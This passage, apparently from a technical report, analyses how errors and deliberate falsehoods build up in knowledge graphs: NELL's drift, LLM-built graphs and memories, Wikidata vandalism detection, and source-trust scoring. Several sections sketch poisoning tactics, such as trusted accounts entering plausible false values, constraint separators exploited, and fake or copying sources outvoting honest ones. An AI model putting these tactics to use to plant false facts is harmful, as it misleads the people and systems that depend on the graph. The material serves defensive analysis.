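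The second safeguard was a list of mutually exclusive categories. The integrator would not promote a phrase to a category if NELL had already placed it in one that excluded that category. When learning a category, the programs also used members of the categories it excluded as counterexamples. Because NELL never demoted a belief, a false one promoted first would block the true one.

NELL also checked types, accepting a relation only if both of its arguments were at least candidates for the right categories. Broad categories in the schema weakened this check. For example, the relation linking a product to its product type accepted any "item" as the type, and NELL filled it with pairs such as Microsoft Office and PC. Only 20 to 44 percent of the sampled beliefs for this relation were correct, depending on the period.

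After every tenth round, a person spent a few minutes reviewing the inference rules that NELL had proposed. The reviewer approved 92 percent of them. One rejected rule would have classified every blog in the media sector as a New York newspaper. A bad rule can produce many false beliefs, so reviewing rules is an efficient use of a person's time. But nobody reviewed text patterns such as "X are enabled in", which can also produce many false beliefs. Carlson and colleagues suggested that NELL should ask people about doubtful patterns, taking no more than 10 to 15 minutes a day.

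### Precision fell from 90 to 57 percent

Several judges assessed whether beliefs were correct, using a random sample of 100 from those promoted in each third of the run. They discussed disagreements in detail before settling on a verdict. Precision is the share of sampled beliefs they judged correct. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the number of promotions.

| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Implied false beliefs |
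|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

The average, weighted by the number of promotions, is 74 percent. With samples of 100, each estimate could easily be off by 6 to 10 percentage points, but the fall from 90 to 57 is too large to be chance. The judges also accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, because NELL did not record when a fact held. The share of statements that were currently true was therefore probably lower than these figures.

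The decline was very uneven, so an overall average would hide the complete failure of one category. Carlson and colleagues checked 14 categories and relations, using 25 beliefs from each period, and most stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy for card games fell from 40 percent to 20 and then to zero, while the number of new "card games" rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. The cause was apparently casino spam, which led NELL to store phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list".

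The paper gives two reasons for the overall decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed better extraction to achieve the same precision. NELL also learned from its own mistakes as if they were correct, which led it to make more.

### How strongly errors feed on errors

The second cause is easier to understand with an illustrative calculation, whose numbers are invented. Let E be the share of statements in the graph that are false. Suppose that the error rate among new statements is

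e + kE

Here e is the error rate if the existing graph were perfect, and k measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. If k is below 1, E settles at the point where new statements are exactly as bad as the graph they join:

E = e + kE, so E = e / (1 − k)

Now add a check that removes half of the incoming errors. The level becomes 0.5e / (1 − 0.5k), ignoring the slightly smaller number of statements that enter. With e = 5%:

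| k | Error share without the check | Error share with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 4.5% |

The check makes the most difference when feedback is strong, because each error it removes would have produced others. Allowing for the smaller batch raises the 4.5 percent to about 5. These results assume that the check catches errors learned from the graph as often as it catches other errors. A check that compares new statements with the existing graph will probably do worse, since errors learned from the graph tend to agree with it.

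Drift can also stay hidden for a long time if the graph never deletes anything, because its early statements dilute the later ones. With k = 0.9 and no check, a graph that starts with 5 percent errors has about 14 percent after growing tenfold and 27 percent after growing a thousandfold. An auditor at either point could easily think the problem was moderate, although the error rate is heading for 50 percent.

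NELL's figures fit a value of k below 1 only if e also changed. In the last period, 43 percent of new beliefs were false, while the error share in the whole graph was between 19 and 26 percent. If e had stayed at 10 percent or less, k would have to be above 1, and errors would keep rising until almost every new belief was false. But e probably rose as the easy facts ran out, and three data points are too few to separate the effect of e from that of k.

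### NELL after seven years

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) covers NELL up to July 2017, by which time it had completed 1,064 rounds. The graph held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. NELL could now delete beliefs whose confidence had fallen, and it stored names separately from the things they refer to. More than a million constraints linked its learning tasks, and most of them penalized violations rather than forbidding them.

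To test whether NELL had become better at reading, the researchers retrained it on its graph from each of 12 points between 2010 and 2016. Each time, they had it propose new beliefs for 31 categories and relations. People judged about 11,000 of these proposals overall. The researchers measured mean average precision, which is higher when correct proposals rank above incorrect ones. The score improved over the years but stayed below about 0.6.

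This is evidence that a system can learn from its own output for years and still improve. It doesn't show that the stored graph became more accurate, because the test scored new proposals, and the result isn't comparable with the 57 percent from 2010. NELL also had human help. The researchers kept adding components, and people sent 85,088 corrections during the first 802 rounds, nearly all of them pointing out false beliefs. That is fewer than one correction for every thousand beliefs in the 2017 graph, but a correction can also prevent the errors that a false belief would have caused. We can't tell how much the corrections contributed without a version of NELL that received none.

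Some errors persisted anyway. NELL learned to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one. Precision among its 1,000 most confident proposals was above 95 percent for rivers but well below 50 percent for machine learning authors. Many of the people wrongly proposed as machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields, and NELL had no competing category, such as human-computer interaction authors, to put them in.

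Although consistency does not guarantee truth, Mitchell and colleagues describe a way to estimate accuracy from it under certain conditions. Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, each does better than chance, and their errors are independent. If programs i and j have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ, their rate of agreement aᵢⱼ satisfies

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

With three programs, there are three such equations, enough to solve for the three accuracies. If every pair agrees 82 percent of the time, each program is 90 percent accurate. But if all three make the same mistakes, they agree every time and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100 percent. Mitchell and colleagues found that NELL's errors were not fully independent. A version of the formula with a weaker assumption came within 0.01 of the true accuracies on average across 15 categories, but NELL was not yet using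 it.

Neither paper tests a deliberate attack on NELL, though the casino spam shows that even text written for other purposes could ruin a category. NELL's programs relied on the web repeating true facts many times, and an attacker can repeat a false claim many times too. Attackers could also have submitted false corrections, since visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers supplied most of the corrections in later years.

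### Drift with language models

NELL's error rates come from extraction methods that are now old. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) gives a more recent figure for a research agent that builds a graph with a language model. Of 6,014 triples from the agent's first pass, 2.4 percent were anomalous, meaning that the evidence did not directly support them or that the model had distorted the evidence. Only seven of these, about one in twenty, influenced a later search before the system corrected them. These figures are encouraging for both e and the strength of feedback, but they cover only one pass, and a triple copied faithfully from a false source would not count as an anomaly.

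Other projects build a graph from a language model's own knowledge by asking it about one entity and then about the entities in its answers. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples produced this way with GPT-4.1. In an automated check of 1,000 triples, 75.5 percent were true and 19.5 percent false. An earlier version, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), became less reliable farther from the starting entity. The share of entities that a web search could verify fell to about 70 percent by the tenth layer, and the model invented characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

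The share of verified statements can fall without the share of false ones rising. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a model write an encyclopedia by following the links in its own articles. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 94 percent one link from the start to 56 percent at six links. The share it contradicted never exceeded 2 percent, while the share it could neither confirm nor refute rose from 4 to 43 percent. Some of those unconfirmed claims may be false, but the fall in supported claims alone does not show that errors were building on each other. The model also wrote each article from its own knowledge instead of learning from earlier articles, so the feedback was weaker than in NELL.

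The clearest recent evidence of harm from repeated updating concerns text memories rather than graphs. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote its notes on how to solve visual puzzles. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes, its average accuracy fell from 58.5 percent without them to 55.1 percent after one pass of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. Bad input was not the cause, because the model had access to correct solutions at every update. In a smaller test on 19 puzzles, notes written from all the solutions at once did no harm, which suggests that the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

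More capable agents did not escape the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents full control of their own memory, accuracy first rose and then fell:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

These scores measure task performance, not the share of statements that are true, and a graph that stores each fact separately may degrade less than notes that a model rewrites. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the original records worked about as well as letting the agent choose when to summarise them, and much better than forcing it to summarise every time. The equivalent for a graph is to keep the source documents and extract triples from them again, instead of deriving new triples from old ones.

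*DIAL-KG* instead checks new facts before they can shape the schema that guides the next round of extraction. When it retired facts on the basis of evidence, it was right more than 98 percent of the time. That figure doesn't count the false facts it failed to retire, which are the ones that cause drift. Measuring those would require sampling the graph at successive stages and having people check whether the sampled statements were true, as Carlson and colleagues did in 2010.

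## Wikidata: a public graph that vandals can edit

NELL received fewer than one human correction per thousand beliefs. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, depends far more on people, because volunteers write much of the graph and do most of the checking. Anyone can edit it, even without an account. By July 2025 it had about 118 million items and 2 billion edits, according to *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025). Search engines and voice assistants draw on it, so a false statement can reach people who have never visited the site.

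### How an edit takes effect

Every item in Wikidata has an identifier beginning with Q, and every property (Wikidata's word for a relation) has one beginning with P. The triple (Q62, P190, Q90) means that San Francisco has Paris as a sister city. Editors can add qualifiers to a statement, such as the date from which it held, and references to its sources. *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* (Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, who has Argentine and Spanish citizenship, with a qualifier dating the Spanish one from 2005. A reference only names a source, so someone still has to read the source to see whether it supports the statement.

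Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Applications can leave out deprecated statements to use only current facts, so editors can retire a statement without deleting it, as they did with the claim that Pluto is a planet. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues counted about 10 million deprecated statements, mostly about stars and other astronomical objects, and 76.5 million that editors had permanently removed.

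Wikidata saves an edit immediately and keeps the earlier version in the item's revision history. Volunteers called patrollers review changes only afterwards, so a false value is live until someone notices it. Patrollers can follow a feed of all recent changes or put particular items on a watchlist, and a filter with hand-written rules tags suspicious edits. They undo damage by restoring an earlier version, and trusted editors also have a quicker "rollback" button. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) examines a sample of edits. In that sample, editors used rollback for 63 percent of the reverted edits that the researchers classed as vandalism, the restore function for 15 percent and other methods for 22 percent.

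In February 2016, people made about 80,000 edits a day to Wikidata, and automated programs made another 200,000. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of about ten edits per second by 2025, or more than 860,000 a day. Patrollers cannot read them all, so Wikidata directs their attention with software that checks statements against rules and software that estimates how likely an edit is to be vandalism.

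### What a schema can check about pump P7

W3C's standard language for such rules is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. Its rules are called shapes. As *A Review of SHACL* (2021) explains, a shape has a target, which selects the things to check, and constraints that they must meet. Constraints can limit how many values a property has, what type they are or what pattern they follow, and *PolicyKG* (2026) notes that a shape can report a failure as a violation, a warning or mere information. A shape for the factory's pumps could look like this:

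```
ex:PumpShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Pump ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:maximumPressureInBar ;
    sh:datatype xsd:decimal ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxCount 1
  ] .
```

It requires every pump to have exactly one maximum pressure, given as a decimal number. If P7's true maximum is 6 bar, the shape has these effects:

| Change to P7's record | Result of the check |
|---|---|
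| Replace 6 with "high" | Violation: not a number |
| Add 9 beside 6 | Violation: two values |
| Delete 6 | Violation: no value |
| Replace 6 with 9 | No violation |

The minimum count helps the shape guard against deletion because it makes an empty field an error rather than an unknown. The shape would not protect the statement that P7 is under a safety recall, because most pumps have no recall and the schema can't require one. It also can't catch a plausible but wrong pressure such as 9, even with a cap on the value.

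Shape Expressions, or ShEx, is another language for describing how data should be structured, and it has the same limitation. Wikidata developed its own system of property constraints before either standard existed. Ferranti and colleagues estimate that 99 percent of Wikidata's properties have at least one constraint. They found that SHACL's core language cannot express two of the 32 constraint types and handles four others poorly or only in part. They could write all 32 as queries in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF data, but some queries took too long for Wikidata's public server.

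Wikidata constraints do not block edits. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) describes them as signals that something is questionable, with no effect on the meaning of the data. This suits a public graph whose rules are often wrong or incomplete, but a second maximum for P7 would stay in the graph until an editor dealt with it.

Some constraints also have exceptions that an attacker could use. The single-value constraint can name a "separator", a qualifier that lets a property have two values if the qualifier differs between them. If the start date were a separator for maximum pressure, a value of 6 bar starting in 2020 would not conflict with a value of 9 bar starting yesterday. An attacker who falsely reported that P7 has a new casing could then add the 9 bar value without violating the constraint.

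### Six million violations, many of them true

Shenoy and colleagues checked five types of constraint on a version of Wikidata with about 1.1 billion statements. Editors mark each constraint as mandatory, suggested or neither, and the researchers call the last group normal. For three of the types, the share of statements that broke the rule was:

| Rule | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
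| The subject has an allowed type | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| The subject also has a required companion statement | 0.02% | 0.82% | 8.01% |
| A symmetric relation appears in both directions | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

These are low rates for the rules that editors take most seriously, but a violation doesn't always mean that a statement is wrong. In some cases the rule is at fault. The property "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke its type rule. Twenty-eight of them described veins, where "towards" gives the direction of blood flow. When a symmetry rule is broken, it may be unclear what the error is. If one person's entry lists a spouse and the spouse's entry doesn't list that person, either the first entry contains a false statement or the second is missing a true one.

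*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about 6 million type violations in Wikidata and says that many of these statements are valid. For example, Wikidata flags the true statement that the film *The Mask* is a notable work of Max, the animal who appeared in it, because the constraint expects a different type of subject.

False statements that break no rule are harder to count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which used Wikidata to write test questions for language models, includes an audit of its questions about obscure facts. About 75 percent of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos, California, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. Both are places, so a type rule accepts either. The audit covered questions chosen to be obscure, so the 75 percent figure shouldn't be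 applied to Wikidata as a whole.

Shenoy and colleagues examined 2.31 million statements that editors had removed from Wikidata and that were subject to a mandatory type rule. They found that 33 percent had broken the rule, compared with 0.08 percent of such statements still in the graph. Breaking the rule is therefore a strong sign that editors will remove a statement, but two-thirds of the removed statements had complied with it. Some of those were probably true, because editors also remove statements to merge duplicates or change the format of a date.

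Editors can also resolve a violation by changing the rule. Ferranti and colleagues' 2025 study found such repairs especially relevant for certain types of constraint. For example, extending the rule for "towards" to cover veins would resolve 28 violations at once. But an attacker who can edit the schema could also make a false statement comply with it.

Peng and colleagues went further and produced a separate, cleaned copy of Wikidata. Three language models voted on whether each class belonged under its parent class. This removed, for example, a chain of links that made a film a kind of "condition". Their program then simplified the type rules and left out every fact that still broke them, about 7 percent of the original 450 million. The copy therefore has no type violations by design. It performed about as well as the original, and sometimes better, on most of the evaluation tasks. But the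 filter also removes true facts about things with missing types, and it keeps false facts that satisfy the type rules.

### Learning to recognise vandalism

A vandalism classifier learns from past edits that people have labelled as vandalism or not. The first large collection for Wikidata, published in 2015, labelled an edit as vandalism if an editor had used the rollback button to undo it. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) describes an enlarged version with 82 million human edits made between October 2012 and June 2016. Editors had rolled back 198,147 of them, or 0.24 percent. A manual check found that 86 percent of the edits labelled as vandalism were vandalism.

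Labels of this kind record only the damage that someone caught. Heindorf and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of all edits, some 800,000, are vandalism wrongly labelled as legitimate, which is four times the number that editors had rolled back. A classifier trained on these labels learns to find the kind of damage that patrollers already notice. If it flags a well-hidden falsehood that they missed, a test that uses the same labels counts the flag as an error.

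Sarabadani and colleagues built their classifier for ORES, the Wikimedia Foundation's service for scoring edits. They asked Wikidata's editors for common patterns of vandalism and received about thirty. The resulting features include whether an edit changes a person's gender, citizenship, date of birth or image, and how many labels, statements and references it adds or removes. Other features include whether the edit is anonymous, how old the user's account is and what rights it has. The classifier is a random forest, which combines many decision trees into one score.

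The researchers took 500,000 human edits from 2015 and used 400,000 of them for training. Patrollers could catch 89 percent of the labelled vandalism by reviewing only the 1.8 percent of edits with the highest scores. This figure may be optimistic because the researchers split the edits at random. A person often makes several related edits in a row, and some of these could end up in the training data and others in the test data.

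The 2017 WSDM Cup, a competition attached to a conference on web search and data mining, set a stricter test. Entrants had to submit working software, which received edits in chronological order and had access to at most 16 edits beyond the one it was scoring. The test covered May and June 2016. Heindorf and colleagues ranked entries by AUC, the probability that a random vandal edit scores higher than a random good one. The best of the five entries was Buffaloberry, which scored 0.947 and is described in *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* by Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues (2017). A reimplementation of the ORES classifier scored 0.884, compared with 0.941 in Sarabadani and colleagues' own test.

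All the entries did better on labels and descriptions than on statements and links. Vandals often put insults or odd capital letters into labels, which software can recognise from the text alone. When they damage statements, they more often enter a wrong fact.

### What a 98 percent saving means when vandalism is rare

In a follow-up check of 10,000 human edits, Sarabadani and colleagues found 17 cases of vandalism, a share of 0.17 percent. Suppose that patrollers use the classifier on 100,000 edits with this share of vandalism. They would review 1,800 edits, and the outcome would be:

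| | Vandalism | Other edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 151 | 1,649 | 1,800 |
| Not reviewed | 19 | 98,181 | 98,200 |
| Total | 170 | 99,830 | 100,000 |

The share of reviewed edits that are vandalism, called precision, is

(0.0017 × 0.89) / 0.018 ≈ 8.4%

So about eleven in twelve edits that patrollers open are not vandalism. The classifier still helps a lot, because patrollers who picked edits at random would open almost 600 for each case of vandalism they found. At 80,000 human edits a day, the classifier would miss about 15 cases a day, or 5,500 a year, which someone would have to find by other means.

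A bot should not revert every edit the classifier flags, because in the example it would undo 1,649 other edits to remove 151 bad ones. Sarabadani and colleagues suggest a precision of 90 to 99 percent for automatic reverting, which limits a bot to obvious cases such as the blanking of a statement. None of the WSDM Cup entries came near that precision at the standard threshold. Buffaloberry's precision was 68 percent, and it caught 26 percent of the vandalism. Its overall accuracy was 99.91 percent, compared with 99.89 percent for a program that approved every edit.

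The share of 0.17 percent is uncertain because the researchers read only some of the 10,000 edits: the 100 with the highest scores, all the reverted ones, and a sample of 100 from each band of scores. Finding no vandalism in a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent in that band, and the low bands contain most of the edits. If 1 percent of all edits were vandalism and the classifier still caught 89 percent of it, 110 cases per 100,000 edits would get past the reviewers instead of 19. The classifier would probably catch a smaller share, because the additional cases are the kind that patrollers miss.

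### Newcomers and trusted accounts

Much of the classifier's accuracy comes from features describing the user who made the edit. Without them, its AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.813, and no threshold let it catch 75 percent of the labelled vandalism while reducing the number of edits patrollers had to review. Sarabadani and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is strongly weighted against anonymous and new contributors, whatever the quality of their work, and that this is probably unfair. It could also harm Wikidata in the long run, because newcomers whose edits are reverted are less likely to stay, and Wikidata needs people to check it.

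An attacker can exploit the same bias. User features only roughly estimate how reliable a source is, and someone can earn a good score by making harmless edits for a few months. The researchers' labelling makes this worse. They counted a reverted edit as vandalism only if its author had no advanced rights, so reverted edits by trusted users, 1,188 in the sample, went into the training data as examples of good edits. They had some reason for this, as they found no vandalism in a sample of 100 such edits. But this labelling gives the classifier no examples of deliberate damage by trusted accounts, and the test can't measure how well it would detect such damage.

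The WSDM Cup included damage by registered users, which the entries detected poorly. Buffaloberry's AUC was 0.938 for edits by unregistered users and 0.820 for edits by registered ones. Heindorf and colleagues conclude from spot checks that registered users' vandalism appears more sophisticated, though some of the reverted edits may have been honest mistakes.

On 19 June 2016, during the two-month test period, a highly reputable user made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits with an automatic editing tool. This was probably an accident, and other editors later rolled the edits back, but they made up 12 percent of all the labelled vandalism in the test. When Heindorf and colleagues left them out, Buffaloberry's AUC rose from 0.947 to 0.988, so this one user accounted for most of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

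### Reading the change with a language model

Trokhymovych and colleagues tried to rely more on the content of edits. Their system, Graph2Text, turns each change to a triple into a short text by replacing the Q and P numbers with their English labels. It adds a prefix to show whether the editor inserted, removed or changed something. A multilingual language model with 178 million parameters, small enough to run without specialised processors, then scores each change. A second classifier combines the average score with facts about the edit and the user, such as the age of the account.

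The researchers trained and tested the system on 4.8 million edits made between September 2021 and September 2023, keeping the last three months for testing, where it reached an AUC of 0.924. To find 99 percent of the reverted edits, patrollers would have to review 29 percent of the test set, compared with 55 percent using ORES. An experienced editor also independently labelled 755 edits, on which Graph2Text scored 0.932 and ORES scored between 0.88 and 0.89.

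These review rates don't apply directly to live edits, because the researchers kept every reverted edit but only a sample of the others. Reverted edits made up 6.2 percent of the test set. To catch 90 percent of them, patrollers would review 9 percent of the set, and more than half of those edits would be damaging. The figures imply that Graph2Text flags about 3.6 percent of good edits at that setting. In the earlier example of 100,000 edits with 170 cases of vandalism, patrollers would review roughly 3,800 edits to catch 153 cases, a precision of 4 percent.

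Graph2Text is somewhat fairer to anonymous editors than ORES. ORES flagged their edits 5.7 times as often as those of registered users, and Graph2Text 4.4 times as often. Part of the gap is justified because anonymous users vandalise more. A version of Graph2Text without user features lowered the ratio to 2.1. It did about as well as a version that used only information about the user and the edit's circumstances, whereas Sarabadani and colleagues' classifier was nearly useless without user features. Trokhymovych and colleagues still kept these features in their final system because combining them with the others performed best.

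An attacker with an old account should find it harder to get past a model that checks the content of edits. The model can probably flag a pop song as an unlikely national anthem, because its training text covered songs and anthems. That text didn't cover P7, so an edit from 6 to 9 bar looks like an ordinary correction. Attackers can also study the system, since the researchers published its code and data. The researchers recognise that this could help someone design edits that avoid detection, but they chose openness so that the community could inspect and improve the system.

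Wikidata still used ORES in 2025. Graph2Text needed further testing with editors and a community discussion before it could replace ORES, and its designers intend human moderators to keep the final decision.

### Damage that lasts, and edits made by software

Trokhymovych and colleagues report that vandalism lasts more than twice as long in non-English text as in English text, although editors revert edits to non-English text more than twice as often. They give no typical survival time in hours or days. Sarabadani and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia which found that when automatic detection went offline, patrollers took longer to revert vandalism and readers viewed vandalised articles twice as often.

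A false statement can spread even if it is reverted after a short delay. In 2017 a vandal edited Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria to list "Despacito", a hit song that year, as the national anthem. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that iPhone users who asked for the Bulgarian anthem then received that answer. Reverting the edit corrects Wikidata but does not by itself correct copies that other services have already made. The incident did little harm because the answer was absurd, and users are also likely to question an absurd answer.

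The published tests provide little evidence about edits by software, even though automated programs already made more than two-thirds of all edits in 2016. Sarabadani and colleagues sampled only human edits, Heindorf and colleagues excluded edits by bots, and Trokhymovych and colleagues kept only edits made through Wikidata's own user interface. The language models behind *WiCleanData* changed a separate copy, so patrollers never reviewed their edits. An agent that edited Wikidata through a tool, under an established account, would most resemble the trusted user of June 2016. The classifiers largely failed to recognise that user's 1,287 errors.

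## Weighing sources by reliability: Knowledge-Based Trust and Nous

Wikidata's vandalism classifiers depend heavily on who made an edit, but an account with a good record can still enter a false value. Truth discovery instead estimates a source's reliability from the statements it makes. A source is reliable if most of its statements are true, and a statement is probably true if reliable sources make it. Each estimate depends on the other, so a program starts with a guess and improves the two in turn. Google's researchers tried this at very large scale, using triples from the Knowledge Vault project.

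### A probability for every triple

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a graph of 1.6 billion triples that software extracted from the web. Each triple has an estimated probability of being true, which is at least 0.9 for 271 million of them. Separate extractors processed text, page layout, tables, and site owners' annotations. A classifier estimated each triple's probability from the extractors' confidence and the number of sources in which each extractor had found the triple.

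The system also considered how plausible a triple was given Freebase, then the largest open knowledge graph. For example, the extractors gave a 0.14 probability that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, because the only evidence was two indirect remarks. Freebase recorded that he grew up in Madison, which raised the probability to 0.61. Across the whole graph, this background knowledge increased the number of triples with a probability of 0.9 or above from about 100 million to 271 million. Such knowledge would not help much with pump P7, because 9 bar is as plausible as 6.

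The researchers checked the probabilities against Freebase. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and relation, and they left it out if Freebase had no value. By this standard, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the triples rated 0.9 were true. The system's AUC, the probability that a true triple ranks above a false one, was 0.959 against Freebase and 0.869 when people judged a sample of the triples instead.

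### False pages and misread pages

If Knowledge Vault contained a false triple, either the web page was wrong or an extractor had misread it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) separates these cases so that a good source doesn't lose trust because of an extractor's mistakes. Its model jointly estimates which value of each fact is true, how accurate each source is, and whether the source contains what the extractors reported.

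"Knowledge-Based Trust" uses the example of eight web pages and Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give his nationality as USA, two give Kenya and two give none. Five extractors of varying quality read the pages and together report USA and Kenya 12 times each, so counting reports gives a tie.

The model first estimates what each page contains. Let R be the probability that an extractor reports a triple that is on the page, and Q the probability that it reports one that isn't. If an extractor reports the triple, it adds ln(R/Q) to the score. If it doesn't, it adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)). The best extractor, with R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, adds or subtracts 4.6. A poor one, with R = 0.33 and Q = 0.22, adds only 0.4 when it reports the triple. On one of the Kenya pages, this poor extractor was the only one to report USA. The total was −9.4, which makes it almost certain that the page did not give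 USA.

The model then weighs the pages. If a source has accuracy A and there are n possible false values, its vote for a value has the weight

ln(nA / (1 − A))

With A = 0.6 and n = 10, each vote is worth 2.7. USA gets 10.8 from four pages and Kenya gets 5.4 from two, so their probabilities are 99.5 and 0.4 percent. The model then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability that its triples are true, re-estimates the extractors' quality, and repeats the cycle.

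The researchers ran this on 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. They measured the average squared error of the probabilities, where 0 is perfect. In one version, every source started with the same default accuracy. In the other, they set each source's starting accuracy by comparing the source with Freebase.

| Model | Default start | Start from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| Treats extraction errors as source errors | 0.131 | 0.063 |
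| Separates the two | 0.105 | 0.054 |

Separating the errors helped, but starting from Freebase helped more. Only 11.5 percent of the labelled triples were true, so giving every triple a probability of 0.115 would produce a mean squared error of about 0.102. With a default start, the model's error was no better than that, although it ranked true triples above false ones much better than chance. Part of the gain from Freebase may be an artefact, since Freebase also supplied many of the test labels. Still, the gain suggests that agreement among sources is a weak guide to truth unless the program starts with some known facts.

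The model scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked by hand 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 offered mostly trivial facts. One was a Hindi film site whose triples mostly record that its films are in Hindi. None of the 15 failed because its facts were false. The researchers separately checked 15 gossip sites, all of which scored in the bottom half, although 14 were among the top 15 percent of sites by PageRank, Google's measure of popularity based on links.

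An attacker could earn a good score in the same way as the trivial sites. Suppose a site publishes 999 correct, easily copied facts about pumps and one false one, a maximum of 9 bar for P7. Its accuracy is 99.9 percent, so with n = 10 its vote is worth 9.2. An honest site with an accuracy of 80 percent has a vote worth 3.7, so the attacker's site outweighs two such sites combined.

### When agreement is evidence

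Suppose P7's maximum is either 6 or 9 bar, and each of several sources is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of 5 sources is then right 68 percent of the time, the majority of 25 is right 85 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. It holds only if the sources are right more often than not. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 25 is right only 15 percent of the time, and adding more sources lowers that further.

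Majority voting also needs independent sources. If 100 of the 101 sources copied the remaining one, their majority would be right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single source. An attacker can break independence by creating fake sources that all give the same wrong figure. Among 100 honest sources with an accuracy of 0.6, about 60 will give the right figure and 40 the wrong one, so 20 fake sources are enough for a tie.

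When a fact has many possible values, honest mistakes tend to scatter among the false ones, so the true value can win with well under half the votes. Google's formula assumes this scatter. With ten possible false values, it counts a source's vote in favour of its claim as long as the source's accuracy is above one in eleven. An attacker breaks the assumption by making all the fake sources give the same false value.

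Copying can mislead the formula even without an attacker. Suppose a datasheet gives 6 bar for P7 and a forum post gives 9, and both sources have an accuracy of 0.6. Each figure gets a probability of 38 percent, and the rest goes to values that nobody reported. If three other sites copy the forum post and the model treats them as independent, the probability of 9 bar rises above 99.9 percent. In the next cycle, the model raises the estimated accuracy of the four sites and lowers that of the datasheet, so the error adds to the evidence for later errors, as in NELL.

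Some methods try to detect copying between sources. *Data Fusion*, a 2015 overview of methods for resolving such conflicts, recommends looking for shared mistakes and gives an example with five sources, two of which copy a third. Accurate sources agree on true values, but there are many ways to be wrong, so sources that share false values probably have a common origin. Accuracy can also indicate which source copied the other. If the data that two sources share is much more or less accurate than one source's data as a whole, that source is more likely to be the copier.

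*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this test is ineffective when sources copy from a good source. An attacker's sites could therefore copy true data about every other pump and share only one false value, the one for P7. The program could treat that shared value as suspicious only if it had already identified 9 bar as false. The survey also describes harder cases, in which several sources copy from one or a source copies through an intermediary.

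Knowledge Vault counted each triple only once per web domain. Repeating a claim on a thousand pages of one blog therefore adds nothing to its count, but someone can still raise it by posting the claim on several domains they register. Dong and colleagues assume that sources are independent and describe copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem.

### Nous: when belief updating helps an agent

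Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, applies similar reasoning to an agent's memory. His system, Nous, stores a probability for every candidate value of an attribute, such as 0.9 for 6 bar and 0.1 for 9 bar. Each new report has a reliability r between 0 and 1. With k candidate values, Nous takes the probability of receiving a report of 9 bar to be

- r, if the maximum is 9 bar
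- (1 − r)/(k − 1), if it is any other candidate value

Bayes' rule then combines these figures with the stored probabilities. A new report can leave the agent's best guess unchanged, whereas the success postulate in AGM revision requires the agent to accept the report. Nous also logs every change with its time and supporting text. If no reports arrive for a long time, the probabilities gradually become more equal.

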